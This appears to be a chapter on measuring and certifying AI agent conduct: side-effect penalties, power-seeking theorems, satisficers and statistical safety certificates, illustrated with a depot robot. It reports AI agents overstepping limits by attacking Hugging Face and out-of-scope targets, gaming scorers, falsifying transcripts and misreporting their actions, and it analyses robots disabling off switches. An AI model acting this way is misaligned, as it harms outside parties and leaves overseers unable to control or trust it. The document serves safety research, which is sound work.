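A side effect is a change the agent makes to the world that the task did not require and the reward does not count. Whoever sets the depot's reward could penalize each takeover, but would have to think of takeovers first. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot that crosses a room and kicks a credit card under the fridge, because nobody thought to penalize kicking credit cards. It also quotes an earlier warning by Amodei and colleagues that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of its environment might cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny advantage, which in the depot is 0.05.

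Researchers have therefore looked for measures that register side effects in general. One of them, relative reachability, asks which situations the agent has made harder to reach. It compares the actual state s with a baseline state b, for instance the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states z of max( R(b, z) − R(s, z), 0 )

Here R(b, z) is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how easily the agent can get from b to z. If R is 1 for reachable states and 0 for unreachable ones, and a broken shelf puts 5 of 100 states out of reach, the penalty is 0.05. The penalty counts only losses of reachability, so a takeover that the robot could undo at any moment might get no penalty in this version, even if the other machines had no power all day.

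The other main measure is attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which Turner developed. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary tasks besides its real one, and penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could do them:

penalty = average over auxiliary tasks i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best expected score the agent could still achieve on task i after taking action a in state s. The second term is the same quantity if the agent does nothing instead. Because of the absolute value, gains in ability count as much as losses.

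Here is the calculation for the depot robot's morning choice, with three auxiliary tasks and invented values.

| Auxiliary task | After doing nothing | After queueing | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the battery above half | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Inspect every aisle | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Hand a load to another machine | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average change (the penalty) | 0 | 0.033 | 0.40 |

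The takeover makes the robot much better at the first two tasks, and worse at the third because the other machines have run down. Without the third task, the penalty would still be 0.30, so the measure detects the takeover even if nobody thought about the other machines. The first robot, which always queues, has an average penalty of 0.033. The second takes over the chargers in 94% of shifts and does nothing in the rest, so its average penalty is 0.376, more than eleven times as high, although both robots have the same expected return.

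The AUP penalty still depends on changes in the robot's own ability to do the auxiliary tasks. If the robot scratches goods that play no part in those tasks, none of the values changes and the penalty is zero.

### What the side-effect experiments found

Turner first tried AUP in small grid worlds and found that it made agents cautious and kept their options open. Surprisingly, this worked even when he generated the auxiliary tasks at random, so that they contained no information about what the designer wanted. His explanation is that an agent that can still pursue many random goals can probably still pursue the right one. If the designers later correct the reward, the agent should still be able to pursue the correct goal, whereas a better reward wouldn't repair expensive equipment that a factory robot had already broken.

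He then tested AUP in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, where a small disturbance can spread far. AUP reduced side effects there too, with little extra computation and without lowering performance on the task.

This is encouraging evidence that an agent can do a task well with fewer side effects, but it comes from simulated grids where a researcher can compare the agent's world with an undisturbed one. Turner writes that he has no reliable way to keep AI agents from seeking power.

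### A penalty tuned for a maximizer

AUP subtracts its penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. If the robot is a maximizer, its designer needs to set λ high enough that queueing scores higher than the takeover. At full speed, queueing scores 0.95 − 0.033λ and the takeover scores 1.00 − 0.40λ, so λ must be above about 0.14. With a λ of 0.2, queueing scores 0.943 and the takeover 0.92.

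Now suppose the depot certifies the combined score and requires at least 0.90. The robot that takes over the chargers in every shift passes with 0.92. The penalty was large enough to change which policy is best, but a policy doesn't have to be the best to meet the threshold. The depot would need a λ above 0.25 to exclude this robot, and even then a robot that takes over the chargers in half its shifts would pass.

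In a combined score, good work on orders can offset takeovers. If the tester reports the two numbers separately, the manager can see 0.94 orders on time next to a takeover rate of 94% without needing to know λ.

### Agents that attacked an outside company

When AI agents work on computer networks, nobody can list all the states or say what the world would look like if the agent had done nothing. Testers in 2026 mostly measured conduct more simply, by stating which systems the agent was allowed to touch and recording when it went beyond them.

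In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through a set of hacking exercises when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, reviews the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 took part in the attack, although they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

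The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had reached a solution. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so an agent could have passed with an answer it had obtained in a forbidden way. An average of such scores, like the depot's share of orders on time, counts every pass equally, however it was achieved.

Many of these agents had mistakenly been given tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. An agent could pass such a task only by doing something other than the intended work, just as a depot robot with a target of 1.00 can reach it only through a takeover. According to OpenAI's report, quoted on Reece's blog (2026), the agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible, and some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning.

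The report is strong evidence that this happened, but weaker evidence of how often. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts come from those involved in the message exchange. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

### Counting runs and counting actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own in July. AISI found 19 distinct actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

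The same records therefore give a rate of 8% if the tester counts runs and 0.16 actions per run if they count actions. Either is a fair measure of conduct, but a certificate has to specify which one it uses, because a single very bad run can account for most of the actions-per-run figure.

In September, AISI published results from simulations built to measure this kind of conduct. AISI gave the models a security test to carry out and recorded whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. These percentages include only completed attacks, not smaller violations.

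Clearer instructions helped only partly. Even after AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside that scope. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, so a tester who counted these requests would have ranked it the most careful of the three. But when an automatic reply told it to use its best judgment, it sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic.

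### Tests that rank the same models differently

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about the two newer models, reporting in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In one of the tests, which OpenAI created after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards went beyond the permitted target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*.

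Both results can be correct. The tests used different tasks and limits, and a conduct rate, like expected return, is an average over the situations the tester chose. GPT-6 Astra may have become better at respecting the kind of limit the earlier agents broke, but worse in the situations AISI set up.

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, since the model may have behaved differently after spotting signs that the environment wasn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give reasons to doubt that a model which attacks a target it takes for simulated would leave a real one alone. They replicated the July incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked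 directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in one.

### Success and conduct as separate results

In a later AISI test, the models had to gain control of a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every one. These success rates don't show whether more capable models behave better or worse. They might suggest worse behavior when combined with the September simulations, and better behavior when combined with OpenAI's own test.

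Even as a measure of ability, the result depends on how the models succeeded. A fault in the test network gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended, so they could skip a step that a real attacker would have to take. A 100% success rate on this network therefore doesn't mean the models would always succeed on the one AISI meant to build.

Developers have started to act on a model's conduct separately from its task performance. OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes went ahead without asking for permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model had improved in other ways, including being less "lazy" on difficult tasks. The company's head of safety systems described a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorized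 actions. A score for completed tasks rewards persistence but doesn't measure whether the model had permission or reported its actions accurately.

A tester can't measure conduct reliably from a record that the agent writes or can edit. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models resemble GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often leave known obstacles out of their reports. In the Hugging Face case, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

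At the depot, therefore, the charging points should keep the log, where the robot can't access it. If they record no takeover in 1,000 independent shifts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that takeovers happen in at most 0.3% of shifts. That limit would exclude three of the four robots that average 0.94.

It would not rule out a robot that leaves the charging points alone but blocks the aisle that leads to them. AISI faced the same difficulty in its simulations, which it had designed using information from earlier incidents. It says that detecting failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

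## Checking whether the target invites power-seeking

The log at the charging points shows how often a finished robot takes them over. Before building a robot, anyone with a model of the depot can work out which targets a robot can reach only through takeovers, and check whether the number in the requirement is one of them.

### Targets that ordinary work can't reach

The minimum takeover rates given earlier for the two-step model follow from its two limits, 0.95 for queueing and 1.00 for taking over the charging points. If a robot takes over in a share s of its shifts, then

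V(π) ≤ s × 1.00 + (1 − s) × 0.95

and solving for s gives

s ≥ (V(π) − 0.95) / 0.05

A target of 0.98, for example, requires takeovers in at least 60% of shifts, while a target of 0.95 or less requires none. The same calculation works for any unwanted action if the designer knows the best expected return with and without that action.

A certified lower bound can therefore be evidence of power-seeking, at the same confidence level as the certificate. With Hoeffding's inequality, certifying 0.98 at 95% confidence would take about 3,750 perfect-scoring shifts. But 1,000 such shifts give a bound of 0.961, which is enough to imply takeovers in at least 22% of shifts.

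The weak point is the 0.95, which has to be the highest return any robot could get by queueing. A tester can't measure that by locking the other machines' charging points and running a few robots, since a better robot may exist. A return above the best one measured this way is a reason to look at the charger log, but it isn't proof. In the depot, the limit comes from the long queues, which lower the return by 0.10 on a fifth of mornings. If the depot bought enough chargers to end the long queues, a robot could reach 0.97 through ordinary work, and a target of 0.98 would force takeovers in only a third of shifts.

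Below 0.95, everything depends on how the robot chooses among the policies that meet the target.

### Counting goals

One body of theory asks what an agent will tend to do if nobody knows its goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power for this purpose in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of this theory, gives the definition as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

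Here R is a reward function, R(s) is the reward in the current state s, V*(s) is the best discounted return the agent can achieve from s, and γ is the discount factor. The average runs over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the current state. Suppose an agent can move from s to any of k final states and stay there, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Its power is then k/(k + 1), or 0.67 for two final states and 0.90 for nine. A shut-down agent has only one state left, so its power is 0.50.

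*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the theory to agents that don't maximize. Its introductory example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost eats Pac-Man, or he survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent in some order. Of the six possible orders, an agent that maximizes value chooses death in the two where death is worth 10 and survival in the other four.

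The count comes out this way because the agent is retargetable, meaning that rearranging the values redirects its choice. If death is best in some order, swapping its value with that of either the cherry or the apple makes survival best. No two of these swaps lead to the same new order, so at least twice as many orders favor survival as death. In the general theorem, if every setting that favors a set of outcomes A has n rearrangements that favor another set B, and these never coincide, then at least n times as many settings favor B as A.

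This is what "most parameter settings" means in the paper. For every setting θ, one takes all its rearrangements and requires

(number that favor B over A) ≥ n × (number that favor A over B)

The inequality excludes ties. It compares rearrangements of the same values, so it doesn't give the probability that a designer will write down a particular goal or that training will produce it.

### Satisficers and quantilizers in the theorem

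In the appendices, Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for agents that choose at random among all options above a threshold, which is how they define satisficing. With a threshold of 3, such an agent accepts the endings worth 10 and 5. In two of the six orders death is worth 0, so the agent always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both pass, and the agent picks between them at random. Two orders favor survival, four are ties and none favors death. The theorem's condition holds, since 2 ≥ 2 × 0, although only a third of the orders strictly favor survival. (The caption to this example mistakenly puts the share at two-thirds.)

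The satisficer, the maximizer, and an agent that picks an ending at random all die a third of the time, averaged over the six orders. None of these rules treats death differently from the fruits except through its value, and averaging over all orders cancels out the effect of those values.

An upper limit doesn't change this. An agent that accepts only endings worth between 4 and 6 always takes the one worth 5, which is death in two of the six orders and a fruit in the other four, the same split as for the maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for every rule that depends only on the expected values of the options, provided that the larger set contains n rearranged copies of the smaller one. The result covers an aspiration-based agent that picks at random among the plans in its interval, but not one that also applies a safety criterion, because its choices also depend on something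 other than expected value.

The result for quantilizers assumes that the base distribution is uniform over the possible outcomes. Suppose a quantilizer in the depot gives equal weight to the four fixed plans (queue or take over the chargers, at slow or full speed) and picks from the top quarter. That quarter is a single plan, taking over the chargers and working at full speed, so the robot does this in every shift. If the base distribution is instead ordinary conduct, with takeovers in 2% of shifts, a robot that picks from the top tenth takes over in at most 20% of shifts. The theorem does not cover quantilizers of this second kind, which are the ones people usually recommend.

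Whether a trained agent is retargetable also depends on its ability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with many rooms in which rewards are rare. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most rearrangements of the rewards for final screens favor leaving. But DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards could redirect it to the others. An algorithm that explores well, such as Go-Explore, can be redirected, and they speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable. The depot has the same problem if its robot has never discovered that it can dock at other machines' charging points. A clean log then reflects the robot's ignorance of the takeover, which a more capable successor may discover.

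### Objections to the count

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but he objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and the rearranged values belong to other, hypothetical agents. To predict behavior from the count, one would have to show that training could easily have produced any of the rearrangements instead. This objection is decisive in the depot because the reward is known to be the share of orders on time, and the forced-share calculation shows directly which targets require a takeover under that reward.

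He also shows that the count depends heavily on how someone lists the states. The theory predicts that agents avoid shutdown because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either that is true, and designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same. In the second case, counting states was a poor guide to the agent's behavior, including its behavior toward shutdown.

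Showing that an agent would keep its options open also doesn't establish that it would harm people. Thorstad points out that money is useful for nearly every goal, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would want power so much that they'd accept disempowering humanity to get it. In 2021, Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that their results extend to taking resources from others.

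In his dissertation, Turner predicted from the theorems that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Two years later he had changed his mind. In a footnote to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he writes "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and lists his two papers on power-seeking. He says he misdirected thousands of hours to such theorems because he had assumed that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek to maximize reward.

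His argument against counting comes from a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope and uses a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new sums than succeed. Based on a count, we would therefore expect the network to fail on new sums, but it succeeds. Counting leaves out the fact that training is much more likely to produce some functions than others.

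The memo mainly addresses a different claim, that language models will become schemers without anyone training them to pursue goals. Turner explicitly leaves out systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about long training on outcomes in many environments, he replied that such training could be a very bad idea. A depot robot trained on its share of orders is closer to that case than to the one he dismisses.

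### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

In 2011 Stuart Armstrong raised another worry about thresholds. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. If U is the quantity it cares about, then in general

E[ U, if a maximizer of U exists ] ≥ E[ U, if a satisficer of U exists instead ]

because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish the agent for being a maximizer.) If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, turning into a maximizer is the easier way to reach its threshold. Unless its designers have very carefully excluded this, he concludes, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

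A depot robot with a threshold of 0.90 could do this by installing a planning program that maximizes the share of orders on time. The planner would take over the chargers in every shift, and a certificate of 0.90 would still be true. Commenters on the post pointed out that the robot could also leave itself unchanged and build a second machine that maximizes that share.

The inequality shows that rewriting is a way to meet the threshold, but not that the robot will prefer it. A satisficer that expects 0.95 from queueing has already met its goal. When a commenter raised this, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would satisfy the requirement, but staying a satisficer might not. His argument is therefore strongest when the agent isn't sure ordinary work will be enough.

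A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected 9 paperclips from a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows that after winning she would accept the 9, because they meet her target, so her expected total is 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and expect a total of 9, so Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the coin toss.

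Sally's trouble comes from applying the same target afresh at each step. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues avoids this by adjusting the target as it goes. At the start, Sally can achieve any expected total from 8.5 to 9. Her target of 9 is at the top of this range, so after a win her new target is 10, the top of the new range from 9 to 10, and she refuses the first prize without rewriting anything. If her target had been 8.75, halfway up the range, her new target would be 9.5, and she would refuse only half the time. She acts like a maximizer only if her target is the maximum she can achieve.

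An aspiration with an upper limit blocks the simplest form of Armstrong's argument. A robot that has to average between 0.88 and 0.92 can't leave all its shifts to a maximizer, which would average 1.00. But it could leave a third of them to one and work as badly as possible in the others. It could also build a program that maximizes the probability of hitting the target.

### Resources spent on certainty

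"Achieve 0.90" can mean getting an expected return of at least 0.90, keeping the expected return in an interval around 0.90, or making the probability of reaching 0.90 as high as possible. That probability can't exceed 1, but an agent may never get it to 1.

Suppose the robot has a single urgent delivery, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot succeeds 90% of the time by ordinary means. Each charging point it seizes halves the risk that it runs out of power on the way. The chance of success rises to 95% with one charging point, 99.4% with four and 99.99% with ten.

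A robot that maximizes its probability of success always gains by seizing another charging point, however small the gain has become. A robot that needs an expected return of at least 0.90 has no reason to seize any, although it still may do so. If its expected return has to stay between 0.88 and 0.92, seizing even one pushes it above that range unless the robot deliberately fails some of the time. A robot that must reach a fixed level of certainty also stops seizing charging points eventually, but higher levels require more of them. It needs four for 99% and seven for 99.9%.

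Armstrong describes how an agent with a bounded utility function may keep obsessively counting the paperclips it has already made, since it can always become slightly more certain of the number. A satisficer that requires only a given expected value has no need to count.

The difference also appears in the two-step model. A robot that queues and works at full speed gets a return of 0.97 after a short queue and 0.87 after a long one, so it reaches 0.90 in only 80% of its shifts. After a takeover, a robot gets 0.90 or 1.00, depending on its speed, so it always reaches 0.90.

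| Goal | Best result without takeovers | Takeovers the goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return of at least 0.90 | 0.95 | None |
| Expected return between 0.88 and 0.92 | Any value in the interval | None |
| At least 0.90 in 95% of shifts | 80% of shifts | 75% of shifts |
| At least 0.90 in 99% of shifts | 80% of shifts | 95% of shifts |
| At least 0.90 in as many shifts as possible | 80% of shifts | All shifts |
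| Between 0.88 and 0.92 in as many shifts as possible | 80% of shifts | All shifts |

In the last row, the robot may also work at any speed between slow and full. It can aim for exactly 0.90 after a short queue, but it can't get above 0.87 after a long one. It can land in the interval every time only by taking over the chargers and then working slowly.

So the upper limit removes the incentive to take over for a higher return, but not for a more predictable one. A limit on how often single shifts go wrong is usually safer than a requirement on the average, but here requiring at least 0.90 in 95% of shifts forces takeovers in three shifts out of four, while requiring an average of 0.90 forces none. Lowering the floor to 0.85 removes the need for takeovers, because a robot that queues and works at full speed never falls below 0.87. The tester therefore has to check the floor and the percentage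 against what ordinary work can achieve, as carefully as the average.

### Interruptions

The same calculation shows when a target gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose the staff switch it off at midday in a fifth of shifts, and the lost afternoon counts as zero. A robot that queues and works at full speed then averages 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.47 = 0.856, which is too low for a threshold of 0.90. If it keeps queueing, it can reach 0.90 only by disabling its off switch in at least 47% of shifts. It can also reach exactly 0.90 by leaving the switch alone and taking over the chargers in every shift.

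An aspiration of 0.88 to 0.92 also fails to prevent this, because interruptions push the return below the lower end, so the upper end has no effect. To meet it, a queueing robot would have to disable the switch in about 26% of shifts. The problem disappears if the staff switch the robot off in no more than about one shift in ten, because ordinary work then still averages 0.90.

The depot could leave interrupted shifts out of the average, but then the robot would gain from being switched off on bad days. If it got itself switched off after every long queue, the remaining shifts would average 0.97. It is better to credit each interrupted shift with the average return the robot would have earned had it kept working. The robot then neither gains nor loses from the interruption, although the depot needs a model to estimate that return.

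### Bounded tasks in trained systems

Two 2026 cases discussed earlier involved trained agents with bounded goals. Metoyer's puzzle agents, whose reward for meeting their needs was capped, tampered with that reward instead of gathering anything. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also had bounded tasks, in that each could only pass or fail its exercise.

The attack fits the idea that agents spend resources on certainty, since it was apparently meant to find out how the scorer worked, which would make a pass more likely. It also fits the forced-share calculation, because many of those agents had unsolvable tasks. If the agents were seeking certainty, solvable tasks might not have stopped them, but if they attacked because they had no legitimate way to pass, checking the tasks beforehand would have helped. The incident doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody gave the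 same agents the same exercises with the unsolvable ones removed.

A depot can run that kind of comparison on its own robot by training three versions and comparing their charger logs. It can train one for an expected return of 0.90, another for an interval of 0.88 to 0.92, and the third for the highest share of shifts at 0.90 or more. With 1,000 independent shifts per version, it could estimate each takeover rate to within about 0.043 at 95% confidence. The target wouldn't explain takeovers by either of the first two versions, because ordinary work is enough to meet it.

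## Which safety aims of aspiration methods a statistical certificate can carry

Takeovers are easy to certify because the charging points can log them. People who design aspiration-based agents also hope for qualities that leave no such record. Dima and colleagues and the SatisfIA project, to which they belong, pursue these aims:

- No extreme optimization. The agent doesn't maximize any function of what happens in the world.
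- Random choice. The agent picks at random among adequate actions, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.
- Low variance. The total stays close to its expected value.
- Closeness to a default policy, for instance one learned by watching people do similar work.
- Low disordering potential. The agent avoids situations from which it could make the world very unpredictable.
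- Few side effects.

The agent applies such criteria when it picks candidate actions. It gives each available action a the scores g₁(a), g₂(a) and so on, one per criterion, with lower scores for safer actions. It then picks an action with a probability proportional to

exp( −β × Σⱼ αⱼ gⱼ(a) )

where the αⱼ are weights and β sets how strongly the scores count. This is called a softmin choice. With a β of zero the agent ignores the scores, and with a very large β it nearly always takes the action with the lowest total.

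Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimizing the total, because optimizing a safety criterion can also have unintended consequences. In one of the project's examples, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest at most six a day. If it strictly minimizes a criterion meant to keep it away from extreme actions, it harvests six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then idles for the rest of the week. With a very similar criterion, it idles for the first four days and has to harvest the maximum on the last two.

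### Disordering potential

The disordering potential of a state measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there, whether on purpose or through an internal failure. The measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy, which is 0 for a certain outcome and ln k for k equally likely ones. Write H(s) for the potential of state s and H(s, a) for the potential after taking action a there. Then

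H(s) = ln Σₐ exp( H(s, a) )

H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( H(s′) − ln P(s′ | s, a) )

where the second sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the end of an episode H is 0, so the agent can work backward from there, as it does for feasible sets. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of different courses the future could take.

In the depot's two-step model, the robot can work slowly or at full speed in the afternoon. That gives two possible courses, so H is ln 2, or 0.69. Queueing adds the uncertainty about the queue, which is short with probability 0.8:

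−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50

The potential after queueing is therefore 1.19, but after a takeover it is only 0.69 because the robot never waits. The takeover is the safer action by this criterion, and softmin with a β of 1 would pick it 62% of the time.

The model leaves out the other machines. Suppose they use ten charging points, and a robot that takes over the charging points can open or close each one. The afternoon then has 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 possible courses, and the potential after a takeover rises to 7.62. Under the same softmin rule, the robot now chooses the takeover 0.16% of the time. So the criterion works here only if the model includes the other machines.

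The formulas count the agent's choices as well as the resulting states. If the robot has two buttons that do the same thing, H goes up by ln 2, even though the world is no less predictable.

Episodes can't reveal the disordering potential, because it depends on what the robot could have done. Suppose two robots queue every morning, but only one works in a depot where locks stop it from using the other machines' chargers. Their logs look the same, yet at the start of a shift the potential is 1.19 for the robot with the locks and 7.63 for the other.

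A tester could take over the controls and try to cause as much disorder as possible. The result is a lower bound on the potential for disorder, since a cleverer attempt might cause more, but a safety certificate needs an upper bound. That has to come from a model or from a barrier, such as the locks, that removes the options for causing disorder. Attainable utility preservation has a similar difficulty. It measures side effects by the difference between the best scores the agent could still achieve with and without an action, and lower bounds on both scores don't bound the difference in either direction.

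A depot with a simulator that can start from any state could estimate the transition probabilities from samples and use them to compute the potential. Dima and colleagues note that some criteria would require a learning agent to learn these probabilities even where it could meet its aspiration without them. More sampling makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't add the ten charging points to a model that lacks them.

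### Distance from ordinary conduct

Closeness to a default policy π⁰ has a formula too. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's policy π from π⁰ is

E[ Σₜ ln( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π⁰(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and the average over the episodes that π produces. It is 0 if the two policies always act with the same probabilities. (While planning, the agent doesn't know its own final probabilities yet. Dima and colleagues suggest a rough stand-in such as 1/(2 + d) for d metrics, or 1/3 for one metric.)

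Here the default is the depot's ordinary conduct from earlier, which is to queue at either speed equally often and to take over at full speed in 2% of shifts.

| Robot | Shifts with a takeover | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always queues, full speed half the time | 0% | 0.02 |
| Takes over in a third of shifts, otherwise ordinary | 33% | 0.68 |
| Always queues, always at full speed | 0% | 0.71 |
| Always takes over, full speed | 100% | 3.91 |
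| Always takes over, works slowly | 100% | Infinite |

Divergence measures how unusual behavior is. The robot that takes over the chargers in a third of its shifts has a lower divergence from ordinary conduct than the one that queues and works at full speed every afternoon, because working that hard every afternoon is unusual.

A tester who can read both policies' action probabilities can estimate the divergence by computing the sum for each test shift and taking the average. A bound like Hoeffding's also needs a limit on how large the sum can get. The divergence is infinite if the robot takes, however rarely, an action that the default policy never takes, and a tester who sees only the actions cannot exclude this with any finite test.

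### What each aim takes to certify

| Aim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Limits on events, costs and side effects that someone records | Logged episodes |
| Low variance | Logged episodes, usually more of them |
| Closeness to a default policy | Episodes, plus the action probabilities of both policies |
| Low disordering potential, keeping states reachable | A model, or a barrier that someone has checked |
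| Random choice among adequate actions | The program, or many runs from the same state |
| No maximization | The program, and how the engineers arrived at it |
| Any of these in untested conditions | Tests in those conditions, or a safeguard that works there |

Statistical certificates are best suited to aims about the probability of an event. Dima and colleagues show how to write such an aim as an aspiration, using a metric that is 1 if the event has occurred by the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. The metric's expected total is then the probability of the event. The depot could ask that the robot fill at least 150 orders in at least 90% of shifts and take over the chargers in at most 0.5%. To certify both claims with 95% confidence, the tester allows each a 2.5% chance of error. If 980 of 1,000 independent shifts reach 150 orders, the lower bound is 93.7%. If none includes a takeover,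 the upper bound is 0.37%. Both bounds meet their targets, so the certificate covers the whole aspiration.

Certifying a limit on variance takes more data. Half the squared difference between the returns of two independent shifts equals the variance on average, so the tester can pair up the shifts and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the pairs. If 1,000 shifts have a standard deviation of 0.05, the certified upper limit on the standard deviation is 0.17. Lowering that limit to 0.10 takes about 13,300 shifts.

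Whether an agent is a maximizer depends on how its program chooses actions, not on how it behaves. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, the opening post of SatisfIA's series on its work, points out that for any action an agent takes, one can afterward invent a function that the action maximizes. The post therefore calls an agent a maximizer only if its program receives a function and searches for the action with the highest value. Suppose one engineer draws the depot robot's settings at random from a list of acceptable ones, and another finds the same settings by searching for the highest score. The two robots will have the same expected return, the same takeover rate and the same result on any other measure of behavior.

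A search for the highest score tends to find policies that exploit flaws in the score, while a random draw from ordinary policies doesn't, so the search gives more reason to worry about harms that no one has measured. SatisfIA's working assumption is that people must write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the agent's learned model of the world, so that others can inspect it. This rules out a single large neural network that does both jobs. It also means that a buyer who sees only a controller's outputs, like the telecom operators choosing among vendors, can't verify that this aim has been met.

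Evidence about untested conditions must also come from elsewhere. A calculation from a model covers every state in the model, including those that no test shift reached, but it is only as accurate as the model's description of those states.

### The maximization inside the Seldonian template

A satisficer's goal fits the constraint part of the Seldonian template, but the template has another part. Thomas and colleagues define the designer's problem as

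arg max f(a), subject to Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i

where a is now a whole learning algorithm, a(D) the solution it returns for data D, and f its usefulness. The algorithms that result maximize too, when they select a candidate for the safety test.

If f is the share of orders filled on time, the depot gets a robot that takes over the chargers in every shift. The constraint V ≥ 0.90 allows this, and the search reaches 1.00.

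An upper constraint of 0.92 stops that, but the engineers still have to choose an f. Suppose they choose the lowest variance, one of the safety aims on the list. A robot that queues and keeps its expected return between 0.88 and 0.92 has a standard deviation of at least 0.03, because some mornings have long queues. A robot that takes over the chargers and works slowly gets exactly 0.90 in every shift, so its standard deviation is zero and the engineers' criterion selects it.

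SatisfIA's working assumption rules out maximizing a function of the world's state or history, but it might allow an agent to maximize the randomness of its own policy, within constraints. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues maximizes the probability of the freely chosen candidate action, within the limits set by the aspiration. A Seldonian algorithm for reinforcement learning, however, usually maximizes expected return, which is the kind of objective the project aims to avoid.

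The engineers can replace this step without losing the guarantee. The safety test doesn't use f, and it limits the probability of releasing a policy that violates the constraint to at most 5% for any candidate they choose without looking at the test data. They could draw a candidate at random from the policies predicted to pass, or make a softmin choice among them. Strictly speaking, the result would no longer be a Seldonian algorithm, because Thomas and colleagues require an attempt to optimize f.

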